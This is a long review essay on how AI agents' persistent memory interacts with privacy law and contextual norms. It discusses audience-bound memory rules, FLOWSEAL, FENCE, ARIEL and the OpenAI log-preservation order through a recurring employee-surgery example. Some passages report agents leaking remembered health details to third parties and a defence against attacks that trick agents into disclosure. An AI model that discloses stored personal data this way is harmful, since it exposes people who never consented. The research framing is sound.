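In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires organisations to decide in advance why they are collecting personal data. They must collect the data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. They may process only the data they need, and keep them only as long as the purposes require. Health data get extra protection. If an employer collects the date of an employee's operation to arrange cover and later considers it when choosing a project leader, it will struggle to show that the second use is compatible with the first. A model that works out the purpose when it retrieves the data does so too late, because the organisation had to specify the purpose when it collected them.

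However, the regulation doesn't specify how many days a calendar agent may remember an operation. It requires someone to write the rule and lets them decide what it contains.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, and the country's Council for AI and Digital Technology, CIANum, considered how these duties apply to agents in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a non-binding note of 20 July. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* (2026) describes the note as exploratory. The note distinguishes an agent's context, which the system deletes when a process ends, from its memory, which persists between processes. Each agent may have its own memory, and several agents may share one, so it becomes hard to establish what the system has kept and for how long. CNIL and CIANum also observe that lawmakers wrote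 the GDPR when people mostly determined what happened to data, whereas an agent can start new processing by itself. The purpose limit is hard to apply to an agent built for many kinds of task, because its processing is hard to mark out.

For persistent memory, the note proposes an isolated memory for each agent, without automatic access to the others. It also suggests dividing memory by processing purpose, for instance through dedicated sessions. Designers could cap the size of each memory and make entries expire after a set time or replace them with newer ones. Another proposal, software that compares the agents' memories to keep them consistent, is hard to reconcile with isolating them. JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* reports that, according to Spain's regulator, an agent's working memory and long-term memory may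 both hold personal data and need controls.

Automatic expiry is easy to inspect and enforce, but a fixed time limit works badly in the surgery example. With a 30-day limit, the entry of 3 March disappears on 2 April, five days before the employee returns. A 90-day limit keeps it until 1 June, almost eight weeks after she is back. The right time to delete the entry depends on when she returns, and the software has to get that information from somewhere.

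Most of the controls in the note are also for the user, who would choose which data the agent can reach and which actions need approval. The employee in the example is not the user. She has rights of access and erasure, but according to the note, people may not know which agent collected their information, where it is or which organisation to ask. CNIL and CIANum conclude that the problem is unsolved.

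### Binding records to their audience

Search by relevance takes no account of who is in the conversation. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, adds a test before the model reads anything. Each record keeps its audience, which is everyone who was present when the agent recorded it, according to the email or chat service. The software may load the record into a later conversation only if

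**V ⊆ A**

where V is the set of people present now and A is the record's audience. In words, everybody now present must have been in the original audience. The agent's owner belongs to every audience. If the software can't tell who is present, it loads only public records. Liu argues that filtering the agent's answer instead would come too late, because the model would already have read the secret.

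Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, extends this to summaries and other derived records. If the software cannot split a summary of several records, the summary's audience includes only people who are in every source record's audience.

In the surgery example, the audience for the employee's email is the employee and her manager, who owns the agent. She also posted a list of project deadlines in a chat with the manager and the colleague who will cover for her, so the audience for the list is all three. A summary of both records has the smaller audience, the employee and the manager.

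| People present | Her email | The deadlines | One summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | Loaded | Loaded | Loaded |
| Manager and employee | Loaded | Loaded | Loaded |
| Manager and covering colleague | Left out | Loaded | Left out |
| Unclear | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The rule keeps the colleague from learning about the operation, but it also hinders the handover. When the agent talks to the colleague, it cannot load the summary or even the dates of the absence, which it learned from the email. Liu suggests that the software write a separate summary for each audience, which keeps the deadlines available. For the dates, someone with the authority can grant the colleague access to a single record, such as a note containing only the dates. The grant does not cover anything the agent later derives from that note. Otherwise, Liu accepts that the rule will block too much,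 and prefers this to software guessing who already knows what.

Liu found no leaks in a first test on 79 synthetic scenarios, then generated 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. Under the audience rule, none of the 200,000 inputs assembled for the model contained a forbidden record, whereas search by relevance alone put forbidden records into 82% of its inputs. Because the rule excludes forbidden records by definition, this result mainly confirms that the software applied it correctly. Less predictably, the rule also made search more useful. The first five results included 97.2% of the permitted records needed to answer a question, against 67.4% for search by relevance alone, because facts about other people no longer took up places. Giving each conversation its own memory reached 74.0%.

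The guarantee holds only if the messaging service identifies people correctly, every route into the model passes through the check, and the list of each summary's sources is complete. The last condition is hard to meet. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) notes that the citations attached to a memory may cover only part of the history behind it. If the agent had read the employee's email but cited only the chat when it wrote its summary, the software would compute too wide an audience and give the colleague access to the summary.

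Even with perfect records, the rule fails in the September case. The manager is alone with the agent and was one of the email's original recipients, so the software loads the information about the surgery. Liu says the design implements "only the recipient slice of contextual integrity" and leaves norms within one audience out of scope.

In *ClawMMU* (2026), the label on each piece of memory lists not only people but also the tasks and sessions that may use it, and derived memory may be used only where all its sources may be. Such a label could keep information about the surgery out of the September decision if somebody had defined "arranging cover" as a task and the software could tell that choosing a project leader was a different task. Labels of this kind can also become too strict. *AgentKernel* (2026) reports that giving a whole session the combined restrictions of everything in it makes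 most of the memory unusable, so it labels each item separately.

### Checking what leaves the agent

FLOWSEAL, Shim and colleagues' defence against the attacks described above, uses information flow control, a long-established computer security method in which labels follow data through a system and restrict where it can go. Before the agent starts, a person registers whom each sensitive record is about and who may receive it, or software does so from contact lists and access permissions. FLOWSEAL then tracks which of these records the agent reads. Anything the agent derives from them inherits their labels, so a summary of two records can go only to someone allowed to receive both.

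When the agent tries to write or send something to anyone else, an interceptor (ordinary code between the agent and its tools) pauses the tool call and looks up the recipient. It lets the call through if the data subject has approved the recipient and blocks it if she has banned them. If she has done neither, a second language model compares the text with the protected records and outputs SAFE or BLOCKED. This model is not given the conversation in which an attacker might have misled the agent. The agent cannot skip the check because it has no other way to send information out.

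FLOWSEAL reduced the share of sensitive items on which the three attacks succeeded to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. The agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% with the procedure in the prompt and 75.9% with the best other defence. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack that asks the agent to delete false statements succeeded 34.7% of the time against an earlier defence and never against FLOWSEAL.

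But the harmless tasks required no sensitive information, so they show little about whether an agent makes the disclosures it should. Shim and colleagues tested such disclosures separately, with data subjects who would consent if asked. With FLOWSEAL, the agent passed on only 32.7% of the information it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the other defences, largely because it asked for consent less often. An office agent this cautious would often withhold information from the covering colleague that the employee was happy to share.

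Another of their experiments shows how much FLOWSEAL depends on a model's judgment. When they replaced the second model with a rule that blocked everything to unapproved recipients, the agent leaked 1.3% of the items but completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that let everything through, it completed 79.4% of the tasks and leaked 24.9% of the items. The formal proof of confidentiality therefore excludes cases where the second model wrongly outputs SAFE. The main weakness is paraphrase, as it was for the keyword reward in training. The proof also assumes that the tools work correctly, and Shim and colleagues do not address attacks that plant instructions in the text an agent reads.

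FLOWSEAL's more important limitation for stored information is that it treats the agent's own memory as inside its boundary. It therefore tracks a note about the surgery but doesn't limit how long the note stays in memory or which of the manager's later tasks may use it.

### A fixed list of what to discard

Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026), in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, describe a simpler kind of rule, which fixes what survives a session at all. Their system, in use at a company, helps staff produce dashboards and reports from data. After a session, the workspace keeps the latest report with its earlier versions and four kinds of information:

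- instructions for the task, such as which colours to use;
- descriptions of the data;
- the settings of tools and data connections;
- technical requirements that the finished report must meet.

It discards temporary files, unapproved changes, the model's reasoning, tool-use logs, records of errors and the agent's workarounds, and the raw data.

No model has to judge whether anything is private. The employee could read the list in a minute and see that if a log or the agent's reasoning mentions her operation, the remark will not be kept after the session ends.

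Pedada and colleagues designed the list to save money, and their tests measured cost and performance, not privacy. In one test, a user gave formatting instructions once and did not repeat them in the next session. The agent completed none of 12 tasks without memory, all 12 with the selected memory, and 8 with the full history of the earlier session, which made it read about twice as much text. The difference between the last two results could be due to chance. On 24 tasks from the company's own work, the agent completed 23 with the selected memory, 19 without memory and 17 with the full history, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiments show that an agent can do recurring work of this kind without keeping its logs, which removes one common excuse for keeping them.

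A list of record types also doesn't cover what the records contain. The workspace's data descriptions include sample rows and, for columns with a limited set of values, a list of those values. If the manager had the agent chart a spreadsheet of absences, the workspace could store the word "surgery" from the column of reasons, and perhaps a sample row with the employee's name beside it. Colleagues who load the shared workspace would receive both. An explicit ban on sample rows would fix that gap, but only after somebody noticed it.

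### Fixed rules with learned descriptions

Gaps like this raise again the objection that opened the case for learning, that nobody can write down every norm. FENCE lets users choose their own rules, which divides the work among more people but doesn't complete it. A more promising answer is to write a few general rules and have a model describe each case in the rules' terms.

In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026; a different Liu and a different Ding) tested such a design on assistants that remember facts about their users. One of their examples is the memory "The user has bought and self-custodied bitcoin since 2013." It helps an assistant answer "How do I buy bitcoin?" because the user doesn't need an introduction to bitcoin. It is weak evidence for what the user should invest in now, and irrelevant to a question about writing a CV.

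When a question arrives, the software retrieves the closest memories as usual. A model then reads the question and all the memories together and records what kind of task it is and whether the answer will be about the user, somebody else or the world at large. In the more detailed of two versions, the model also splits each memory into separate statements and records each statement's type, whom it concerns, how well founded it is and whether it is still current. Fixed code, rather than the model, uses these descriptions to assign each statement one of five permitted uses or a denial, and removes every denied statement before passing the rest to the answering model. The other version works on whole memories and has explicit defaults for doubtful cases, keeping instructions and current preferences and dropping beliefs and unverified facts.

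The measure closest to privacy was cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of the user's life turns up in an answer about another. The more detailed version reduced leakage from 44.0% to 14.5% with Qwen3.7-Max as the answering model and from 37.0% to 22.5% with Kimi-K2.6. It did not help with GPT-OSS-120B, where leakage was 64.0% before and 70.0% after, a difference that could be chance. All the answering models used the same descriptions, so differences in labelling cannot explain why GPT-OSS-120B did so much worse.

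On a second benchmark, Liu and Ding measured the combined rate of four kinds of failure, including using a preference outside its proper scope and letting a stored opinion distort a factual answer. The rate fell from 46.2% without rules to 39.5% with the simpler version and 37.4% with the more detailed one. However, the assistant more often failed to apply a preference that it should have applied. This happened in 14.7% of cases without rules, 22.3% with the simpler version and 20.0% with the detailed one. Before the experiment, Liu and Ding had set a target for the detailed version of at least a 10-point improvement, with no task losing more than 3 points of accuracy. It missed both parts of the target, improving by 8.8 points and losing 6.0 on personalisation.

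People can inspect the rules in this design, but the descriptions are still a model's guesses, and a further test suggests that they are the weak part. The test used pairs of questions in which the same memory was appropriate in one situation but not in the other. The labelling model classed 56% of the statements that needed restricting as ordinary context, and the code denied only 8%. Only 11.9% of the questions that called for a restriction received it in full. Liu and Ding caution that some of the reference answers may have been ambiguous, so some of these apparent errors may not be the model's.

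For the surgery example, a company might write a rule that health information given for scheduling must never be used to decide who gets which work. In September the software retrieves "Surgery on 17 March". To apply the rule, it needs the entry to be described as health information given for scheduling, and the manager's question as a decision about work. If the model describes the entry as a past calendar event, the code will let it through every time. An auditor can find that wrong description on file, whereas a model that simply mentions the surgery leaves no such record. The company can also reduce the guessing by labelling the entry when the agent writes it, as Ding and colleagues recommend, because on 3 March the email still states the purpose. The model would then have to interpret only the September question.

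## The view that the people concerned must be asked

A rule that health information given for scheduling must never affect work assignments would protect the employee in the surgery example. It would fail a colleague who mentioned her bad back while arranging a week off and hopes the manager will remember it when he assigns jobs with a lot of travel. The information and the decision are much the same in both cases, but the two women want opposite things. The agent can't work out which of them it is dealing with from better training on what most people think or from a better-drafted rule. Supporters of asking conclude that the answer has to come from the person concerned.

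People differ in this way even about data that the law treats as especially sensitive. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), seven participants welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability or facts about their body, because it spared them from disclosing these again. One complained that a smart speaker could not remember they were blind. Another proposed ending retention after a year.

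*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) measures how badly general norms predict individuals' privacy judgments. It uses surveys in which people had judged many information flows, and compares models' verdicts with each person's own. The F1 score it reports is high only if a model approves most of what the person approved and little else (100 is perfect). For data held by smart home assistants, GPT-5 scored 27.1 on approvals with only its general knowledge, 58.4 with a list of norms drawn from the survey, and 79.0 with 60 of the same person's earlier answers. Some of that last gain may come from learning whether the person tends to say yes. Still, pooling many people's annotations into one reward, as PrivacyAlign does, can at best teach a model the typical answer, which in this study often differed from the individual's own.

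### What people want an AI to forget

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked people what they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. They collected 179 incidents from 146 adults in the United States. Three researchers independently coded the same 30 incidents and merged their codes into 14 categories, which two researchers then applied to the rest. The team added a fifteenth category, stigmatised or taboo activities, during coding. After 96 participants no new category had appeared for some time, so the team recruited 50 more as a check and still found none. The two researchers coded the incidents independently with the finished list and agreed strongly (kappa = 0.83).

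Six of the categories overlap with data that the GDPR or California's privacy law singles out: health, sexual and intimate bodily information, ethnic and cultural background, ideological beliefs, finances, and identifying information such as locations and account credentials. The other nine are largely missing from those legal lists:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Legal and administrative proceedings | A custody case, a disciplinary procedure |
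| Professional identity and career-sensitive information | A job search, poor performance |
| Romantic and intimate relationships | A crush, a breakup |
| Family and close relations | Private facts about a child or sibling |
| Risky interpersonal relationships | A conflict with a coworker or neighbour |
| Emotionally vulnerable disclosures | Loneliness, shame |
| Negative self-image | Feeling incompetent or unattractive |
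| Adverse life events and trauma | Bereavement, abuse |
| Stigmatised or taboo activities | Drug use, recovery from addiction |

Even within a category, people may want an assistant to remember some facts but not others. Someone may be happy for it to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed. AI companies also treat sensitive information differently. According to Xu and colleagues, a setting that Anthropic introduced in August 2026 keeps topics such as health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory, but its public documentation doesn't mention emotional vulnerability, negative self-image or career-sensitive circumstances. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory may include sensitive information and recommends a temporary chat to anyone who wants to avoid this.

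The researchers recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so they give no figures for how common each wish is. Participants also could not report harm from a memory they had never noticed.

### Turning choices into standing rules

Xu and colleagues built the categories into FENCE, a memory gate that decides whether information may enter an assistant's lasting memory. All 15 categories start switched on, and users can switch off any they don't want protected. A language model on the local machine labels each message. If a message falls into a protected category, the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory, but the assistant can still use it to reply. By default, the conversation also disappears from the user's history after 24 hours. The user can extend this to three days or a week, keep the conversation visible but out of memory, or release it into memory.

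The gate depends on the labels. On 1,300 test messages, FENCE's local model, Qwen3.5-9B, found 82% of the labels that a majority of three researchers had assigned, and 68% of its labels were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, with about the same share correct. The researchers had judged only whether a message belonged to a category, not whether anyone would want it protected. One participant pointed out that a novelist may want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past.

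In the surgery example, FENCE would protect the secret but disrupt the handover. If the manager described the operation in a chat, FENCE would also keep the dates and the covering colleague's name out of memory, and the chat would disappear from his history the next day. Some participants raised the same problem. One mentioned chats that run for months and contain a single sensitive passage, and another suggested removing only the sensitive details.

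Fifteen people compared FENCE with an assistant whose memories they could inspect and delete only afterwards. Each sent both systems the same prepared message, a fictional version of something they had once wanted an AI to forget. With the ordinary assistant, only three found the memory settings on their own, while seven asked it to forget. The table gives their median ratings.

| Measure | Ordinary memory | FENCE |
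|---|---|---|
| Usability (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Trust in how the system manages memory (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Understanding of what the system remembers and why (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Mental effort (1 to 9, lower is easier) | 4 | 3 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the reduction in effort was not. Xu and colleagues also infer from the ratings that participants lost no useful capability under the stronger protection. An hour with a fictional account is a poor test of that, because the loss comes weeks later, when a user has to explain everything again. The comparison also measured participants' opinions of FENCE, not how often it kept out the information each of them wanted kept out.

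The participants' choices are better evidence than their ratings that the people concerned must be asked. Four participants protected all 15 categories. One let the assistant remember their professional background so they wouldn't have to repeat it in every chat. Another thought of AI as a stranger and worried less about race or religion, which a stranger could readily know. Someone else treated certain emotional disclosures like diary entries, which were fine to write down, but didn't want the assistant to bring them up later.

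### Facts that should expire

People also differ over how long a memory should last. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends, partners or fictional characters. The findings on memory come from eight of them. One didn't want a passing mood remembered at all, and said that if the companion had to remember it, "one week is enough." Another user's companion asked "are you okay?" two days after a low mood, when the user was happily singing karaoke. It also kept treating a cold from weeks earlier as current.

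They also objected when a companion turned a few experiences into a fixed label. One user was sometimes outgoing, but the companion treated them as introverted in every situation. Such a label is a derived copy, so deleting the old conversations might not remove it.

The same group complained when a companion forgot things, and valued one that picked up a shared activity where they had left it. One person wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others talked about inspecting, correcting or deleting what it had stored. Guo and colleagues regard these wishes as compatible, because permissions to keep, use and mention a fact are separate. Eight people are too few to show which wishes are common, but their answers make a single expiry date for "moods" or "health" look unpromising.

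### Reasoning from earlier answers

Nobody can answer a separate question about every fact, so an agent must generalise from the answers it has. Flemings and colleagues designed ARIEL to do this by logical entailment, checking whether an earlier decision by the user implies an answer to the new request.

ARIEL describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity. For every parameter except the data subject, a language model builds a ladder of levels. Higher levels mean more sensitive data, a less trusted recipient, or a weaker purpose or safeguard. The model bases the ladders on the user's earlier answers and fills gaps from general norms. ARIEL then compares the new request with each earlier one that differs from it in at most one parameter, and applies two rules to the levels of that parameter:

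**earlier request approved, and new level ≤ earlier level → approve**

**earlier request refused, and new level ≥ earlier level → refuse**

If several earlier answers apply, ARIEL follows the majority. If none applies or the vote is tied, it returns "undetermined" and the agent asks the user.

Suppose the employee in the surgery example has her own agent, which answers requests from her workplace. Its ladder for data has five levels: the dates of her absence (1), the fact that she is having surgery (2), the name of the hospital (3), her diagnosis (4) and her medical records (5). She has already let the agent tell her manager about the surgery so that he can arrange cover, but has refused to let it tell him her diagnosis for the same purpose.

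| New request | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, to the manager, for cover | Level 1 is below the approved level 2 | Approve |
| Medical records, to the manager, for cover | Level 5 is above the refused level 4 | Refuse |
| Hospital, to the manager, for cover | Level 3 is above the approval and below the refusal | Undetermined |
| Surgery, to the manager, for choosing a project leader | The purpose is further from the one she approved | Undetermined |

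The last row is the September question, and ARIEL would ask her instead of guessing. The approval doesn't apply because the new purpose is on a higher level, and the refusal doesn't apply because it differs in two parameters. ARIEL judges only disclosures, but similar reasoning could work for storage. For example, someone who lets an agent keep a fact for a year would presumably also let it keep that fact for a week.

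Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on the smart home survey and on Shvartzshnaider and colleagues' survey about student data, using 60 earlier answers from each person. On the student data, ARIEL with GPT-5 scored 84.8 on approvals. GPT-5 alone scored 74.4 when it read the same answers and could answer "undetermined". The paper reports this as a 40.6% reduction in error, because the distance from a perfect score fell from 25.6 to 15.2 points.

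That figure overstates how well ARIEL reasons. ARIEL left 47% of the requests undetermined, against 2% for GPT-5 alone, and the scores exclude undetermined requests. GPT-5 without ARIEL's rules scored 82.0 on just the requests that ARIEL decided, so most of the gain came from recognising which requests the earlier answers could settle. That ability is still useful for an agent that is supposed to ask when in doubt, and GPT-5 largely lacked it.

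The researchers examined 20 wrong ARIEL judgments. Ten came from a faulty ladder, often because a recipient such as "housemates" had come up only once or twice. Five came from placing something on the wrong level. In the other five, people had contradicted themselves. One person had refused to share bank details with a finance app when the stated purpose was making transactions, then approved the same request with no purpose given.

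### Learning from corrections

ARIEL also cannot detect when someone has changed their mind. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PAHF, the system mentioned earlier. When a request is ambiguous and the agent's memory holds nothing relevant, the agent asks the user and stores the answer before it acts. If the user objects to the result, the agent uses a model to check whether the objection is worth remembering. If so, it rewrites the closest existing note or adds a new one.

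Language models played the users in tests on household tasks and online shopping. The agents first learned each user's preferences and then took a test without further help. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents got right.

| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
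|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Only asks beforehand | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Only takes corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand ended up performing worse than an agent with no memory. Once it was confident in its notes, it saw nothing to ask about and kept acting on preferences the users had given up. Liang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that if preferences change K times, an agent that fixes its notes after the first error following each change makes at most about K errors from outdated notes, however many tasks it does. An agent that never takes corrections keeps making these errors.

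One error per change does little harm when the error is the wrong drink. With privacy, the first error may be telling the team about the surgery, which no correction can undo. Corrections also require somebody to notice the error. A user sees at once that the agent has brought cola instead of tea, but nobody sees a sentence in a memory entry, and PAHF leaves its notes unchanged when the user says nothing. The tests included no private information, so they are better evidence that agents can learn preferences from corrections than that they can learn privacy norms that way.

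### The burden of asking

Frequent questions wear people out. Flemings and colleagues point to "privacy fatigue", in which people who face constant requests stop paying attention and lose effective control of their data. ARIEL left 24% of requests undetermined with GPT-5 on the smart home survey and 47% on the student data. At those rates, an agent with 50 such decisions a day would ask 12 to 24 questions. It would ask a new user more questions, because it would have no earlier answers to use.

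The usual reply is that an agent can ask once and store the answer as a rule. FENCE does this, and participants liked not having to clean up after each conversation, although the study found no clear reduction in effort. Xu and colleagues add that storing too much is worse than storing too little, since a user can supply a missing memory later but can't easily undo an unwanted one. This is true when a chat assistant's user is present, but less so when a colleague opens the shared folder on 17 March and finds no handover notes.

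Asking permission to mention a painful subject can also do harm, because the question brings the subject up. Guo and colleagues wrote a prompt, RECONSIDER, that tells an AI companion to ignore a memory, let it shape the reply silently, mention it or ask first. The prompt requires any such question to be easy to decline and not to reveal the memory's content. This is hard to do well, because "May I use something you told me in March?" is too vague to answer, while a clear question about a surgery, for example, would reveal it to anyone who can see the screen. No users judged the replies, but two AI judges preferred RECONSIDER's to those from a short basic prompt, by 15 and 23 percentage points. In a smaller comparison with a prompt that kept RECONSIDER's general advice but dropped its rules about memory, the margins were only 6 and 8 points.

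Stored answers, like stored corrections, can be as sensitive as the information they protect. ARIEL's records and ladders show how far someone trusts their parents, partner and housemates. Xu and colleagues similarly noted that choosing which categories to protect in FENCE could itself reveal something. Systems with lasting memories do reveal sensitive information. In a proof of concept in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Gemini wrote emails to third parties that revealed 71% of the remembered attributes at least once, including health problems and a family estrangement, although the conversations that led to those emails hadn't mentioned them. Keeping preferences on the person's own device would reduce the risk. ARIEL makes this more practical, since it raised the approval score of Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on one, from 63.4 to 80.4 on the student data.

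### People who are never asked

Gemini also disclosed relatives' names, which points to a more serious objection. The methods above rely on the user's answers, and ARIEL assumes that the user is the data subject. In the surgery example, an agent using these methods would learn the manager's preferences, not his employee's.

FENCE's health category covers anyone's health, so it would keep her operation out of the assistant's memory only if the manager happened to leave the category on. If he switched it off so that the assistant could remember his own allergy, the assistant could remember her surgery too. One participant remarked that a label like "personal identifying" leads users to think only of information about themselves.

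An agent also has to work out whom to ask. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested this for interdependent privacy, in which one person's privacy depends on what others do with shared data such as contact lists, group chats and meeting notes. Eight open models were given 97 generated scenarios. Six scored above 90% at recognising that the data belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% at naming the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate. The scores for recognising shared ownership and judging appropriateness probably overstate the models' ability, because in every scenario the data belonged to several people and sharing it was inappropriate. The models came from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so current models may well do better.

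Supporters of this view can reply that the agent should ask the data subject. FLOWSEAL already lets her approve or ban recipients. In the surgery example she has answered in advance, since she wrote in her email that the reason should stay between her and her manager. An agent that stored those words with the dates would not need to ask her again. If it did have to ask, though, she might not feel free to refuse a request from her manager's agent.

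An agent can't reasonably contact everyone whose information it stores. Suppose a supplier's email to an office mentions that a driver is off work with depression. To ask the driver whether it may keep this information, the office's agent would have to find his address and write to him about his illness, which would tell him that a company he has never dealt with knows about it. The agent would then have to store his answer. Discarding the information without asking him seems better, but the agent would then be following a default he didn't choose. Somebody has to write that default or train the agent to infer it.

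## Whether the context reveals which norm applies

An agent can infer a sound default for the driver's illness only if something it can see shows what the default should be, and sometimes nothing does. Suppose two companies use the same office agent, and an employee at each has had an operation and asked her manager to keep it quiet, as in the surgery example. The emails, calendar notes and memory entries are identical except for the names. At one company, a lawyer has told the personnel director by phone to keep every record of the absence because the employee may sue. At the other, the manager has promised the employee in person that the agent will forget the matter once she is back. The day after her return, the first agent should keep its memory entry and the second should delete it. No one wrote down the call or the promise, so the agents have the same evidence and no basis for acting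 differently.

### The best possible guess

Now take 100 companies whose workspaces look the same to the agent. In 70 of them the entry should go, and in 30 it should stay. If the agent deletes with probability p, it can expect to make this many errors:

**70 × (1 − p) + 30 × p = 70 − 40p**

The number is lowest when p is 1, so the best the agent can do is delete every time and be wrong in 30 cases.

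| What the agent does | Entries wrongly kept | Entries wrongly deleted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Deletes in a random 70% of cases | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Always keeps | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. Training can reduce an agent's errors to 30 by teaching it that deletion is the more common answer, but it can't reduce them further, and a careful person with the same files would do no better.

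The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrongful deletion is c times as bad as a wrongful retention, always deleting does as much harm as 30c wrongful retentions and always keeping does as much as 70, so keeping is better once c exceeds about 2.3. A company afraid of a court might well set c that high, and its agent would then keep everything and break 70 promises. The employees would probably choose a lower figure. If the two errors are equally bad and the agent can ask somebody who knows the answer, asking is worthwhile whenever a question is less than 0.3 times as bad as an error.

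The minimum number of errors also falls when the agent can see more. If 80 of the 100 workspaces had a correct retention label and the other 20 were split in the same proportion as before, the best guesser would be wrong in only 6. The dispute is therefore about how often the agent has access to the deciding fact. Some models use that fact well when they have it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied only the evidence of who had authorised an operation, and two of the eight configurations tested judged all 160 cases correctly.

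### A court order that changed a deletion rule

In 2025, the fact that decided whether OpenAI could delete certain chats came from outside its systems. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), its usual policy is to remove a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. In January, Wang had refused to order wholesale preservation, but had asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users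 wanted deleted. The company's later answers did not indicate that it would do so without an order.

On 16 May, Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider, and on 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Deletion, which normally looks like clear evidence that someone wants a record gone, became a reason to keep the record in this case.

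The parties later agreed to end the duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts associated with a list of web domains, wherever those accounts were.

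The same chat could therefore fall under different rules depending on who deleted it, when and where:

| Who deletes the chat, and when | What OpenAI had to do with it |
|---|---|
| A Plus subscriber in New York, March 2025 | Remove it within 30 days, under its usual policy |
| The same subscriber, June 2025 | Preserve it, and go on keeping it after the October agreement |
| A Plus subscriber in London, June 2025 | Preserve it, until the October agreement lifted the duty |
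| A user of ChatGPT Enterprise, June 2025 | Remove it within 30 days, because the order did not cover Enterprise |
| The subscriber in New York, November 2025 | Remove it within 30 days, unless the account is associated with a listed domain |

An agent couldn't tell from the chat which row applies, because the account type and location are in other records and the order is in a court's files. But the order was public, and once OpenAI's staff knew of it, they could move the affected logs to a separate store with restricted access. A company could likewise give its agents a visible legal hold, which is an instruction to suspend deletion. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) advises businesses to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product, and to include prompts, outputs and embeddings in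 their inventories. An agent could learn to respect a hold only if somebody had written it down, which would also make the two workspaces in the opening example look different from each other.

Mistakes in this area can lead to legal disputes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Accused of Lying to Court in Newspaper Lawsuit* (2026) and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* report that in July 2026 the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court to sanction it, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs, among other things.

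### Facts that the text leaves out

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that privacy judgments need information beyond the text. In one example, Alice messages Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies by asking about custody of the children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave her secret in Bob's. A reader has to know what the custody question implies to recognise it as sensitive, and has to know whether Alice minded Charlie finding out to judge Bob's message to Charlie.

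Brown and colleagues add that the number of people who know something is a poor guide to whether it is private. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for a year before they published. The findings then became public, but the sources' identities still had to stay secret. Publication therefore changed how the journalists' old messages should be treated, even though their text stayed the same.

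Part of this argument rests on the weakness of language models in 2022 and is much less convincing now. The point about missing information doesn't depend on how good the model is, but it applies less strongly to agents than to the training data that Brown and colleagues discussed, because an agent can often open the calendar, the address book and earlier threads. Their remedy, training only on text that people meant for the public, has no equivalent for an office agent, which works largely with private text.

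In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the missing facts matter. The 493 original cases in PrivacyLens all describe improper flows, so they paired each with a similar but proper one and asked three models from early 2025 to judge them. In one case, an insurance agent sends information about her clients to a coworker in a Slack message. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, assuming that the company's security rules covered such messages. The benchmark labels this flow "inappropriate", but the case description doesn't specify the company's rules or whether the coworker needs the information.

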